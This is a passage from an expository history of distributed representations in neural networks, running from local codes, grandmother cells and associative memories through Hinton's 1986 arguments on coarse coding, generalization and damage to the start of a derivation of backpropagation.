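# Distributed representations in neural networks, from Hinton's 1986 account to sparse dictionary features

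## Local and distributed codes, and what was known before 1986

A distributed representation encodes each item, such as a word, a face or a colour, as a pattern of activity over many simple, neuron-like elements in a network. Each element takes part in the patterns of many items. A local representation instead gives each item its own element. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart drew the contrast in these terms in their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*, and later research on artificial neural networks mostly follows them.

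The choice between a local and a distributed code affects how much a network can store and how easily anyone can find out what it has learned. An investigator could label each element of a network with a purely local code, but in a distributed code the labels belong to combinations of elements, and nobody knows in advance which combinations to examine. This is now a practical obstacle for people who study large language models, but the codes and most of the trade-offs between them are much older than those models.

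### Units, patterns and directions

A neural network consists of connected units, or neurons. Each unit has an activity, a single number, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers the next unit's. In artificial networks, the units usually form layers, each feeding the next.

The activities of a layer's *n* units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector **h** = (h₁, …, hₙ). Bau's lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) treat each unit as one axis of an *n*-dimensional space, called the activation space, in which every possible activity pattern is a point. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion among the units' activities. With two units, the direction (1, 1) means both are equally active, and (1, −1) means the first goes up and the second goes down by the same amount.

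The simplest thing a later unit can do with such a pattern is a linear readout. It multiplies each activity by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > θ ?

The sum is the dot product **w**·**h**. For patterns of a given length, it is largest when **h** points in the same direction as **w**, and zero when the two are at right angles. The threshold divides activation space in two with a flat surface, and the later unit responds to patterns on one side. A single later unit can therefore detect a property if and only if a flat surface can separate the patterns that have the property from those that lack it. If no such surface exists, the network needs at least one more layer of units to detect the property.

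A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and it need not correspond to a single unit. Suppose a layer of two units represents one feature along (1, 1)/√2 and another along (1, −1)/√2. Both units respond to both features, so one unit's activity is not enough to determine the value of either feature. Yet a readout with weights (1, 1)/√2 recovers the first feature exactly and is unaffected by the second, because the two directions are at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and others, makes the general point that if the features lie at right angles, a linear readout works as well as it would with one unit per feature. A code can therefore use every unit to represent every feature without representing more features than it has dimensions.

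### Thorpe's coloured shapes

*Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* distinguishes local from distributed codes by how many different stimuli a given neuron responds to. People often describe a distributed code as one in which many neurons respond to a stimulus, but this is wrong because a local code can also use many neurons. A brain with a thousand identical neurons that responded only to red triangles would still have a local code.

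In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four codes that binary units could use to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Olah (2023) revisits the example in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, and examines what a later unit could read from each code.

| Thorpe's name | Units | Can one later unit pick out "green"? | Can the code show two objects at once? |
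|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-local | 8 | Yes | The properties, but not which go together |
| Semi-distributed | Probably 6 | Yes | No, even the list of colours can be ambiguous |
| Highly distributed | 4 | Usually not | No |

The local code has one unit for each of the sixteen objects, such as the red triangle or the red square. A later unit can detect green with a weight of 1 from each of the four green-object units, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a threshold of ½. Any other subset of the sixteen can be detected the same way, including unusual ones. Olah's example is a unit that responds to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. When two objects appear at once, their two units turn on, which identifies both objects unambiguously.

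The drawback of the local code is the number of units it needs. Adding a third property with four values, such as size, increases that number from 16 to 64. A linear probe is a readout that a researcher trains to detect a property from a network's activity. Olah also notes that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code, although nothing in that code stands for red as such. A probe's success therefore does not show that the network itself uses the property as a feature.

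In the semi-local code, four units stand for the colours and four for the shapes, and each object turns on one of each. A single unit now stands for green, and a third property needs only four more units. But a unit can no longer respond to just black circles and white triangles. If its weights from the black, white, circle and triangle units are *b*, *w*, *c* and *t*, and its threshold is θ, then responding to those two objects requires *b* + *c* > θ and *w* + *t* > θ. Staying off for black triangles and white circles requires *b* + *t* ≤ θ and *w* + *c* ≤ θ. The first two conditions together imply that the four weights sum to more than 2θ, and the last two imply that they sum to at most 2θ, so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

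Encoding two objects at once can also be ambiguous. A red circle with a blue square activates the units for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a red square with a blue circle. When a network encodes several items at once, the code may not show which properties belong together. This is called the binding problem. Bau describes the same ambiguity for points on a plane, with one group of units for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical. This code works for a single point, but with two points it doesn't show which *x* goes with which *y*.

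Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses separate groups of units for colour and shape, and represents each colour or shape as a pattern across its group. Olah doesn't give the total number of units, but his illustrations (units A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square) suggest three for colour and three for shape. A later unit can still detect green by adding A and B, subtracting C, and using a threshold of 1½, which only the pattern with A and B on and C off exceeds. With two objects, the code does worse than the semi-local one. There are four ways to have one colour present and six ways to have two, but three binary units have only eight patterns for these ten cases. Some cases must therefore share a pattern, so the code can't always distinguish which colours are present, let alone which colour belongs to which shape.

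The highly distributed code uses four binary units, whose 2⁴ = 16 patterns are just enough for sixteen objects. Every pattern is used, so one object is represented by all four units being off. Olah observes that a linear readout cannot in general pick out a colour or a shape from such a code. There are 1,820 ways to choose which four patterns belong to the green objects, and by direct count a single threshold unit can separate those four from the other twelve in only 88 cases, about one in twenty. The readout fails mainly because the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, rather than because there are so few units. If a designer reserved two of the four units for colour and two for shape, green would be readable again, since each colour would have its own setting of two units.

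A highly distributed code becomes ambiguous when two objects appear together, however the patterns are assigned to objects. If one object has the pattern 0011 and the other 0101, together they produce the pattern 0111, which already represents a third object.

Thorpe named the four codes as points on one scale from local to distributed. Olah, writing in the 2020s, thinks these names mix two separate strategies, composition (building an object from independent features) and superposition (representing more items than there are units).

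### One neuron, one meaning

Long before Thorpe's example, physiologists had to guess which sort of code the brain uses, and many leaned towards single neurons with fixed meanings. The best-known statement of this view is Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which sets out five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to conscious sensation. One is that researchers trying to understand the nervous system should look at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller. Another is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. A later one is that a high-level neuron stands for something like the sort of event that a word describes.

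Barlow called for few *active* neurons, not a neuron for every object. A handful of word-like neurons firing together could describe a scene that none of them represents alone. This is closer to the semi-local code in Thorpe's example than to the local one.

The extreme version is called the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The name started as a joke. According to Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional Russian surgeon who cured a patient of his troublesome mother by removing the brain cells that encoded her, then moved on to grandmother cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, dates the story to 1967. A few years earlier, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had developed a serious theory of such cells, which he called "gnostic units".

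Barwich explains why people took seriously the idea of a cell for a particular person. Recordings had shown that individual neurons respond to some inputs and not others, and specialised cells seemed to cluster in particular regions. In the visual system, each stage appeared to combine the outputs of the one before, with cells for edges feeding cells for more complicated shapes. If this continued through enough stages, it seemed natural to expect a cell for a particular person at the end.

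Few researchers believed literally in the grandmother cell. Barwich quotes someone from the period who doubted that such a cell existed but had "no good alternative to offer". On her account, nobody refuted the idea, which was too vague to test because people disagreed on whether the cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers later made the claim more precise. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes his definition, in which a unit in a local code stands for one familiar thing, contributes directly to the representation of nothing else, and has an output that one can interpret by itself. That version is testable, and later recordings from the human brain revealed some remarkably selective cells, which Thorpe discusses in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed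 Representations*.

### Memories in shared connections

The other tradition behind the 1986 account began with a failure to locate memories in the brain. Karl Lashley spent decades training rats on mazes and then removing parts of their cortex. How much they forgot depended mainly on how much tissue he removed, and surprisingly little on where he removed it from. He called the apparent ability of one part of an area to do the work of another "equipotentiality". He had evidence of something like it, but no mechanism to explain it. *Distributed vs. local representation*, a reference article, discusses equipotentiality alongside the different idea that one set of connection weights can hold many associations.

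In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that if one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together therefore join into a "cell assembly", and activity in part of the assembly can set off the rest. Hebb's basic idea is compatible with either a local or a distributed code. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* classes his theory as localist, on the grounds that each concept has its own coherent group of neurons. That seems right if the groups share no members, since each assembly is then a grandmother cell with redundant copies, but if each neuron belongs to many assemblies, the code is distributed.

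In 1969, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins published a model of memory in which stored pairs of patterns explicitly share switches. Input wires cross output wires in a grid, with a switch at every crossing. Storing a pair activates the input wires of one pattern and the output wires of the other, and turns on every switch where two active wires meet. Switches that are already on stay on. During recall, the input pattern is activated again. Each output wire adds up the active inputs that reach it through switches that are on, and it fires only if it receives all of them.

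The correct output wires always fire, but an extra wire also fires if other stored pairs have closed all the switches it needs. These extra wires are the only errors, and they become more common as the grid fills up. The memory was called "non-holographic" because it spreads each record over the whole grid, much as a hologram spreads each record over the whole plate, but does so without optics. It is also efficient, and can hold close to ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per switch when the grid is large and each pattern has only a few active wires.

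The linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972, uses graded weights instead of switches. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) stored pairs of vectors, a "key" and its associated data, by adding up products of their components in one matrix. The word "distributed" was already in use for memories of this type. It appears in the titles of Willshaw's 1971 doctoral thesis and of Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö's chapter on the whole family of models, *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*. These models distribute the stored record across the weights, whereas Thorpe's codes concern the activity of the units.

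### How a linear memory recalls, and what goes wrong

Suppose the memory has to return the output **x**₁ for the key **q**₁, the output **x**₂ for the key **q**₂, and so on. For each pair, take every output unit and every key unit, multiply their activities, and add the product to the weight of the connection between them. This is Hebb's rule in arithmetic form, since a connection grows when the units at both its ends are active. In matrix notation the weights are

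W = **x**₁**q**₁ᵀ + **x**₂**q**₂ᵀ + …

To recall, present a key and let each output unit take its weighted sum. Presenting **q**₁ gives

W**q**₁ = **x**₁(**q**₁·**q**₁) + **x**₂(**q**₂·**q**₁) + …

If the keys have length 1, then **q**₁·**q**₁ = 1 and the first term is exactly the wanted output. The remaining terms are crosstalk, or interference. They are the other stored outputs, each scaled by the overlap between its key and the one presented.

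The keys **q**₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and **q**₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 share their first unit, and their overlap is (1·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 + 0·0)/2 = ½. If the outputs are **x**₁ = (1, 0) and **x**₂ = (0, 1), the weights into the first output unit are **q**₁ and those into the second are **q**₂. Presenting **q**₁ then returns (1, ½), which is all of the first output plus half of the second.

A threshold of ¾ on each output unit would remove this error, but errors accumulate as more pairs are stored. If the keys are random directions over 1,000 units, two of them typically overlap by only about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Yet for unrelated outputs of equal length, 100 stored pairs produce crosstalk about 0.3 times as large as the wanted output, and 1,000 pairs produce crosstalk about as large as the wanted output.

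Perpendicular keys avoid the problem. If the second key had been (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, the overlap would have been zero and recall would have been perfect. A local code is a special case in which each key is a single active unit and each memory is stored in that unit's connections. But a layer of *n* units can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular keys, whether the code is local or distributed.

Overlapping keys can still give perfect recall if none of them is a weighted sum of the others and each output is stored with an adjusted key. In the example, **x**₁ can be stored with (4/3)(**q**₁ − ½**q**₂) in place of **q**₁. This vector has a dot product of 1 with **q**₁ and 0 with **q**₂, so presenting **q**₂ no longer brings up any of the first output. Adjusting the second key in the same way removes the remaining crosstalk. The memory is still limited to *n* keys, and the learning rule is no longer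 simple, because the right change to each weight now depends on all the keys in the memory.

The memory suffers from crosstalk, but it tolerates damage well. Kohonen also considered matrices in which only a random sample of the elements keep their values and the rest are zero. In a large memory with well-spread keys, losing a tenth of the weights at random weakens every recalled output by about a tenth and adds some noise, but erases no particular memory. This is much like what Lashley saw in his rats. As Hinton and colleagues explain, a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere in the network, but the weights allow the network to re-create it. Each weight helps to re-create many patterns.

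Geoffrey Hinton's network of 1981 extended this kind of storage from pairs to facts of the form "*a* stands in relation *r* to *b*". If *a* and *b* are alternative patterns over the same units, the network cannot easily represent both at once, for the same reason that Thorpe's highly distributed code fails with two objects. Hinton gave each role in the fact its own group of units, one for the agent, one for the patient, and one for the relationship. The pattern in the relationship group, with the help of a fourth group, controlled how the agent and patient groups affected each other. Within each group, a concept was still represented by a pattern over all the units.

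His simulation also used the overlap between patterns. Concepts of the same type shared part of their pattern, so learning a fact about one changed weights that the others used, and the fact partly carried over to them. In Kohonen's memory, the same effect would have counted as crosstalk.

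## The 1986 argument for spreading concepts over many units

By the early 1970s, Willshaw, Kohonen and Anderson had shown that many associations can share one set of connections, though with crosstalk between them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart set out to explain why anyone should accept this crosstalk when a simpler code, with one unit per concept, was available. Their chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume book on neural networks as models of the mind, built on *Distributed Representations* (1984), a technical report that Hinton had written alone.

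At the time, many cognitive psychologists treated thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give the English past tense as an example. On the symbolic view, a speaker retrieves the sounds of a verb and adds the regular ending, while a separate memory supplies exceptions such as "went". But many exceptions partly follow the rule. "Kept" and "said" change the vowel and still take the regular ending, so it is hard to decide which verbs the rule should handle and which the memory should.

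Hinton and colleagues saw distributed codes as a way for a parallel network to implement symbolic schemes, such as semantic networks, in which labelled links join concepts, and production systems, which are collections of if–then rules. They did not see the codes as rivals to these schemes. They added that the implementation matters because it makes some operations easy that are awkward on an ordinary computer, such as finding a memory from part of its content. It also lets many partly fitting rules apply at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. But they suspected that the symbolic schemes might capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

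Hinton's 1986 account is compatible with different parts of the brain doing different jobs. A network needs separate groups of units, or modules, for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, but two mental images are alternative patterns in the same module.

### Recalling an item from part of it

People can often name someone from a description such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if part of the description is wrong. An ordinary computer stores each item at an address and needs the address to retrieve it. A program can compute an item's address from its content if the cues contain no errors and the useful combinations of cues are known in advance. Otherwise the computer has to search for the item that fits best, and it cannot discard an item for failing to match one cue, because that cue may be wrong.

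In a distributed memory, the description activates some of the units in the item's pattern, and the connections activate the rest. Hinton and colleagues call the property that each unit stands for a "microfeature" and treat each connection as a "microinference", a weak rule about which microfeatures go together. One can score a pattern by how badly it violates these rules. If sᵢ is 1 when unit *i* is active and 0 when it is not, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*, the score (leaving thresholds aside) is

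E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

with the sum taken over all pairs of units. Two active units with a positive weight between them lower E, and two with a negative weight raise it. Hold the cue units fixed, and let the other units switch one at a time whenever switching lowers E. Since E never rises, the network eventually reaches a stable pattern, one that no single switch can improve.

That pattern may still be a poor answer, because a much better one may be several switches away. To avoid this, Hinton and colleagues favoured making the units switch partly at random, with a bias towards lower E, and gradually reducing the randomness. The better an item fits the cue, the more likely the network is to produce it.

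A pattern can be stable because the network stored it, or because the weights that store several other patterns happen to support it. The network keeps no separate record that would distinguish the two cases. Hinton and colleagues compared this to human memory, in which people also mix recall with plausible reconstruction and may not notice the difference. They considered such shared strengths and weaknesses the best psychological evidence for distributed codes. The evidence is indirect, since a quite different mechanism could also produce false memories.

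### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Distributed codes generalize in this way without an extra mechanism if the patterns for the two animals overlap.

Suppose that each ape's pattern has four active units, two shared by all apes and two of its own, and that one output unit stands for "likes onions". All the weights start at zero. To learn a fact, the network changes the weights from the active units by equal amounts until its output is correct. Learning that chimpanzees like onions (an output of 1) brings each of the four weights to ¼. The gorilla pattern includes the two shared units, so it now gives an output of ½, although the network has not been trained on any facts about gorillas.

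The network next learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, training on all three facts until it gets them right. The shared weights fall to ⅛ each and the chimpanzee's own weights rise to ⅜, while the gibbon's and orangutan's own weights become −⅛. The output for gorillas drops from ½ to ¼. It would have risen to ¾ if gibbons and orangutans had liked onions as well. This matches the description by Hinton and colleagues, in which the estimate for gorillas falls because liking onions now looks like a peculiarity of chimpanzees, but may stay above its starting value.

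The generalization in this example requires one group of units to represent the type "ape" with the same activity for every ape, while another group distinguishes the individual species. General similarity between the patterns is not enough. Types can overlap, since one subset of units may be common to all apes and another to all pets. They can also form a hierarchy, in which more general types use fewer units. Perpendicular patterns prevent crosstalk, but they would also prevent this generalization.

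A local code can imitate this generalization. In some semantic networks, activity spreads from the unit for chimpanzees to the units for similar animals, so knowledge attached to one partly applies to the others. Hinton and colleagues admit that this is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed code, because activating a concept turns on many units in both cases. The main difference they see is that the local network keeps one unit as a "handle" for each concept. The handle is a convenient place to attach an arbitrary fact, such as a name, and it makes it easier for the designer to know what the parts stand for. They warn that this understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

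### New concepts without new units

Learning a new concept in a local network requires deciding that the concept needs its own unit and then finding a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate the chance of finding one if the network cannot grow new connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, a given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being connected to any particular other unit and a 1 in 10¹² chance of being connected to six particular units. Even with a million candidates, the chance that at least one is connected to all six is only about one in a million.

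In response, advocates of local codes proposed networks in which concept units communicate through several layers of intermediate units, so that some path almost certainly joins any two concepts. Hinton and colleagues object that each path uses up several intermediate units, and that reserving a unit for one path wastes nearly all its other connections.

A distributed network can add a concept gradually, by changing many weights slightly until a new pattern becomes stable. It can also split one pattern into two variants as experience separates them. Choosing the pattern for a new concept is difficult. A random one would probably have the wrong effects on the rest of the network, and correcting them would require large changes to weights that other concepts also use. The best choice is the pattern that requires the least change to the weights, but Hinton and colleagues had no complete procedure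 for finding it. Hinton's family-tree network, also from 1986, learned its patterns from examples.

### Two dots in a plane

Most of these benefits come from letting patterns overlap, but overlap also makes it harder to represent several things at once. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the binding problem with dots in a plane, using separate groups of units for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate the same four units as two dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).

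The separate groups also limit what an output unit can detect when only one dot is present. Suppose an output unit should respond to a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂) but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). No choice of weights works, for the same reason that none could make a unit respond to just black circles and white triangles in Thorpe's semi-local code.

Having a unit for each combination of *x* and *y* solves both problems. Such units are called conjunctive because they respond only when two or more properties occur together. However, this is a local code, which needs a separate unit for every small region of the plane.

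Often a network needs only a few conjunctions. Hinton and colleagues consider three-letter strings that begin with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end with *g* or *r*. Of the eight possible strings, only "wig" and "leg" count as words. A final *g* is evidence for a word, but *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* are no help individually, because each occurs in exactly one of the two words. Units for individual letters therefore cannot drive a correct word detector directly. Adding a unit for *wi* and another for *le* is enough, without a unit for each whole word. If these two units and the unit for *g* each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 1½ passes "wig" and "leg" and rejects the other six strings.

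A designer can spot the useful pairs in this example, but in a larger problem it is hard to know which conjunctions the network needs or how many properties each should combine. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the network should learn these conjunctions.

Hinton's 1986 account also uses a form of conjunction to represent objects with parts. The pattern for a whole cannot be the sum of the patterns for its parts, because containing another pattern already marks one thing as a kind of another, as when the pattern for "chimpanzee" contains the pattern for "ape". The account therefore combines each part with its role before adding the patterns together. In a sentence, one pattern would stand for George as the one who acts and a quite different one for George as the one acted upon. The pattern for the sentence would be the sum of these combined patterns.

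Some sentences contain other sentences. *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives the example "Jacques was annoyed that Tony helped George". For these, Hinton suggests compact "reduced descriptions" that can serve as parts of a larger pattern and that the network can expand again when attention turns to them. In 1986 Hinton and his co-authors had only sketched the machinery needed to compress and expand patterns in this way. Researchers soon began to dispute how well distributed codes can handle such structure.

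### Broad tuning and accuracy

Hinton and colleagues show that a population of units with large, overlapping response zones can locate a dot more precisely than a population with small zones, even though a single unit locates it better when its zone is small. They call this approach "coarse coding".

"Distributed Representations" (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives each binary unit a circular zone of radius *r* and scatters the centres of the zones at random. A dot activates every unit whose zone contains it. The accuracy of the code is the number of different patterns of active units that occur as the dot moves a fixed distance.

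As the dot crosses a square of side 1 in a straight line, the pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within a distance *r* of it. With *n* units, this strip of width 2*r* contains about 2*nr* centres. The dot enters and leaves each of these zones once, so the pattern changes about 4*nr* times, ignoring the edges of the square. With 100 units of radius 0.1, it changes about 40 times. A local code with 100 units in a 10-by-10 grid distinguishes only ten positions along the same line.

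For a feature with *k* continuous properties, the strip becomes a *k*-dimensional cylinder. Its length is fixed and its cross-section grows as r^(k−1), so the accuracy *a* obeys

a ∝ n r^(k−1)

Specifying a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers. In a coarse code for such edges, doubling the radius of every unit's zone improves the accuracy by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and doubling the number of units doubles the accuracy. In a local code, *n* units divide the whole space between them, so accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of *n*, where *k* is the number of dimensions. A million units would give ten intervals for each of the six numbers, and doubling that accuracy would take 64 million units.

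Coarse coding helps only when there is more than one dimension. For *k* = 1, r^(k−1) is 1 whatever the radius, so there is no advantage, as Hinton notes in the lecture. He also gives a two-dimensional example without random zones. A local code for a fine grid of 90 by 90 cells needs 8,100 units. The fine grid can be replaced with three coarse grids whose cells each cover a 3 by 3 block of fine cells, with the second and third grids shifted diagonally by one and two fine cells. A point then activates one unit in each coarse grid, and the three active cells overlap in exactly one fine cell. Each coarse grid needs about 900 units, so the code uses about 2,700 in all, a third of the original number.

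Coarse coding is more efficient than a local code because it uses each unit more often. A binary unit that is active with probability *p* conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. That is one bit if the unit is active half the time, but only about 0.08 bits if it is active once in a hundred times. In a local code with many units, nearly all are off at any moment, so most of their capacity goes unused.

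Neurons that respond to complex features often do so over a fairly large part of the visual field. Hinton and colleagues speculated that these large zones might serve to locate a feature accurately, whereas most researchers interpreted them as a step towards recognizing the feature wherever it appears. The calculation shows that large zones could locate features accurately, but not that the brain uses them this way, and it assumes units that switch reliably at the edges of their zones.

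### When coarse coding fails

When two dots lie further apart than the diameter of a zone, no unit responds to both, so the active units form two separate clusters, one for each dot. When the dots are closer together, some units respond to both, and the pattern may fit several pairs of positions. Hinton distinguishes accuracy, which is how far a point must move before the pattern changes, from resolution, which is how far apart two points must be for the code to distinguish them. Larger zones improve accuracy but worsen resolution.

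The features present at any one time must therefore be sparse. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest zones about as wide as the usual spacing between features. If features are so dense that the units of a local code would already be active half the time, broader tuning can only do harm, because the units have no spare capacity.

Coarse coding also restricts what the rest of the network can do with the pattern. Nearby points activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effect on a later unit that adds up the active units' effects. This is useful when neighbours need similar responses, as they nearly always do in spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, but a handicap when they need very different ones. A further layer of narrowly tuned units could separate them, but a network that needs such a layer no longer has a reason to use a coarse code. Hinton and colleagues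 also note that coarseness tends to increase at each step when coarse codes act on one another, a difficulty they leave for further research.

Coarse coding has an analogue for separate items such as words. Each unit responds to a set of words instead of a region of space, and the active units together identify the one word that belongs to all their sets.

### From spelling to meaning

Getting from a word's spelling to its meaning is a hard test of the idea, because spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Cat" and "cot" differ by one letter but are unrelated in meaning, so the overlap that helped with the apes should only cause interference here. Hinton and colleagues chose the task because it favours local codes, which can link any spelling to any meaning by giving each word its own unit.

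Their alternative has three layers. The bottom layer represents the letters in their positions. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words that share a simple spelling property, such as all four-letter words beginning with HE. The top layer contains units for sememes, which are elements of meaning. Each word-set unit sends input to the units for all the sememes of the words in its set. A sememe unit becomes active only if every active word-set unit sends it input, as in Willshaw's memory.

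The correct sememes always receive full input. A wrong sememe becomes active only if every active word set happens to contain some other word with that sememe. Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning includes the sememe, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of word-set units that a word activates. One of the *w* words is the word being read, which does not have the sememe. The chance that none of the other *w* − 1 words has it either is (1 − p)^(w−1), so a given set supports the wrong sememe with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). If meanings are assigned independently, the chance that all *u* sets support it is

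f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

If each set contains one word, *f* is zero, as it should be for a local code. The number of word-set units needed is the number of words multiplied by *u*/*w*, because each word uses *u* units and each unit's set contains *w* words. The results for *u* = 10 are as follows.

| Words per set, *w* | Word-set units per 100 words | *f* if 1% of words share the sememe | *f* if 10% share it |
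|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0074 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.23 |
| 40 | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 |
| 80 | 12.5 | 0.0024 | nearly 1 |

With sets of 20 words, the network needs half as many middle units as a local code. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sememes. If each belongs to 1% of words, a word will activate a wrong sememe about once in 40,000 readings. If each belongs to 10% of words, a word will activate about 210 wrong sememes on each reading, twice the number of right ones. The saving in units therefore depends on each sememe belonging to few words, just as coarse coding in space depends on features being sparse.

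The calculation leaves out two ways to reduce errors. Learning could adjust individual weights to remove the most common errors, and connections among the sememe units could suppress a stray sememe that does not fit any familiar meaning. Missing connections would cause more errors, since a correct sememe might then receive too little input. Lowering the threshold would compensate, but it would also activate more wrong sememes.

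### Damage and relearning

Hinton's group studied these extra effects by building a small network with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. The 20 "words" were random three-letter strings. Each sememe had a 0.2 chance of belonging to a word's meaning, so a typical word had six sememes. The word-set units connected to all the letter and sememe units, and the sememe units also connected to one another. The units switched partly at random, as described for recall from partial cues.

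After long training, the network produced exactly the right set of sememes 99.9% of the time. Each word used many word-set units, each of which served many words. The result shows that, contrary to intuition, overlapping patterns can support arbitrary associations. It is little evidence of efficiency, because a local code would also have needed 20 middle units for 20 words. The network also had ample storage, with more than 1,600 adjustable connections to learn 600 on-or-off values, 30 for each word.

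The network also depended heavily on effects that the formula omits. If each word activates half of the word-set units, then *u* and *w* are both 10, and at *p* = 0.2 the formula gives *f* = 0.24, or about six wrong sememes per word, about as many as the correct ones. Training and the connections among the sememes had to remove nearly all of these errors.

The group then removed each word-set unit in turn and tested every word 25 times after each removal, for a total of 10,000 tests. The network made 140 errors. In a local network with 20 word units, each removal would have destroyed one word completely, for a total of 500 errors. In the distributed network, each removal instead made the network slightly less reliable on several words.

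In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The damaged input to the sememe units was apparently close enough to that meaning for the connections among the units to complete it. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition following brain damage in which someone may read PEACH aloud as APRICOT. The words confused in the simulation were less similar in meaning than that example suggests. They differed on about 9.3 of the 30 sememe units, compared with 10.3 for the words in general. The wrong word also usually shared a letter with the right one.

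In another experiment, the group added random noise to all the connections of the word-set units, changing each weight by about half its size on average. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. The undamaged figure is lower than 99.9% because the network had less time to settle on each answer. With further training, accuracy rose much faster than it had from the same level during the original learning. According to Hinton, the original learning had to build 20 strong stable patterns and balance them against one another, while the noise upset the balance but left most of the patterns in place.

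Accuracy also improved on words that the group left out of the retraining. When the group retrained the network on 18 words, accuracy on the other two rose from 30% to 90%, and for another pair it rose from 17% to 98%. The word meanings were random, so the 18 words contained no information about the missing two. Hinton and colleagues explain that every word had helped to set the same weights, so retraining on some words removed part of the noise that affected the rest. They regard this recovery as a distinctive sign of distributed representations, because separate units for each word would not produce it. But when the group retrained the network on only 15 words, accuracy on the other five fell slightly.

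Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove that the effect occurs in linear networks. They consider an output unit with *n* weights that has learned no more than *n* random associations, and they model forgetting as random noise in the weights. Relearning *m* of the associations removes the noise along *m* of the *n* directions in weight space. On average, the squared error on the other associations falls by the fraction *m*/*n*. Relearning 90 associations therefore removes 90% of the error on the others if the unit has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000. Stone and Jupp describe the recovery in most earlier simulations as small and short-lived, and note that their proof may not extend to some kinds of nonlinear network.

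Evidence from people is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Stone and two colleagues, volunteers learned the positions of letters on an unfamiliar keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some positions improved their memory for others. But Stone and Jupp cite a study that found no such improvement.

In a linear network, spontaneous recovery depends on overlap between the input patterns. If a forgotten pattern is perpendicular to all the relearned ones, relearning them does not change its output, even if every pattern uses every unit. Spontaneous recovery is therefore evidence that the patterns overlap, and some distributed codes would not show it.

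## Networks that learned their own codes, and early attempts to read them, 1986 to 1995

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart left open how a network should form the pattern for a new concept. In the associative memories of the 1970s, the experimenter supplied the patterns, often picking them at random. Random patterns make a memory easy to analyse, but experimenters who wanted facts about chimpanzees to carry over to gorillas had to design similar patterns for the two by hand.

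In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network that developed suitable patterns from only a list of facts. He used backpropagation, a learning procedure that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams described the same year. Other researchers soon trained larger networks this way. Because no one had designed the codes in these networks, researchers had to work out what they were.

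### How backpropagation shapes a code

Backpropagation is a way to train hidden units, the units that lie between a network's input and its output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *z*, and its activity is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *z* grows. If yⱼ is the activity of output unit *j* and dⱼ is the activity it should have, the error on one training example is

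C = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

Because the activities change smoothly, one can calculate how a small change in any unit's total input would affect the error. For an output unit, this effect is

δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

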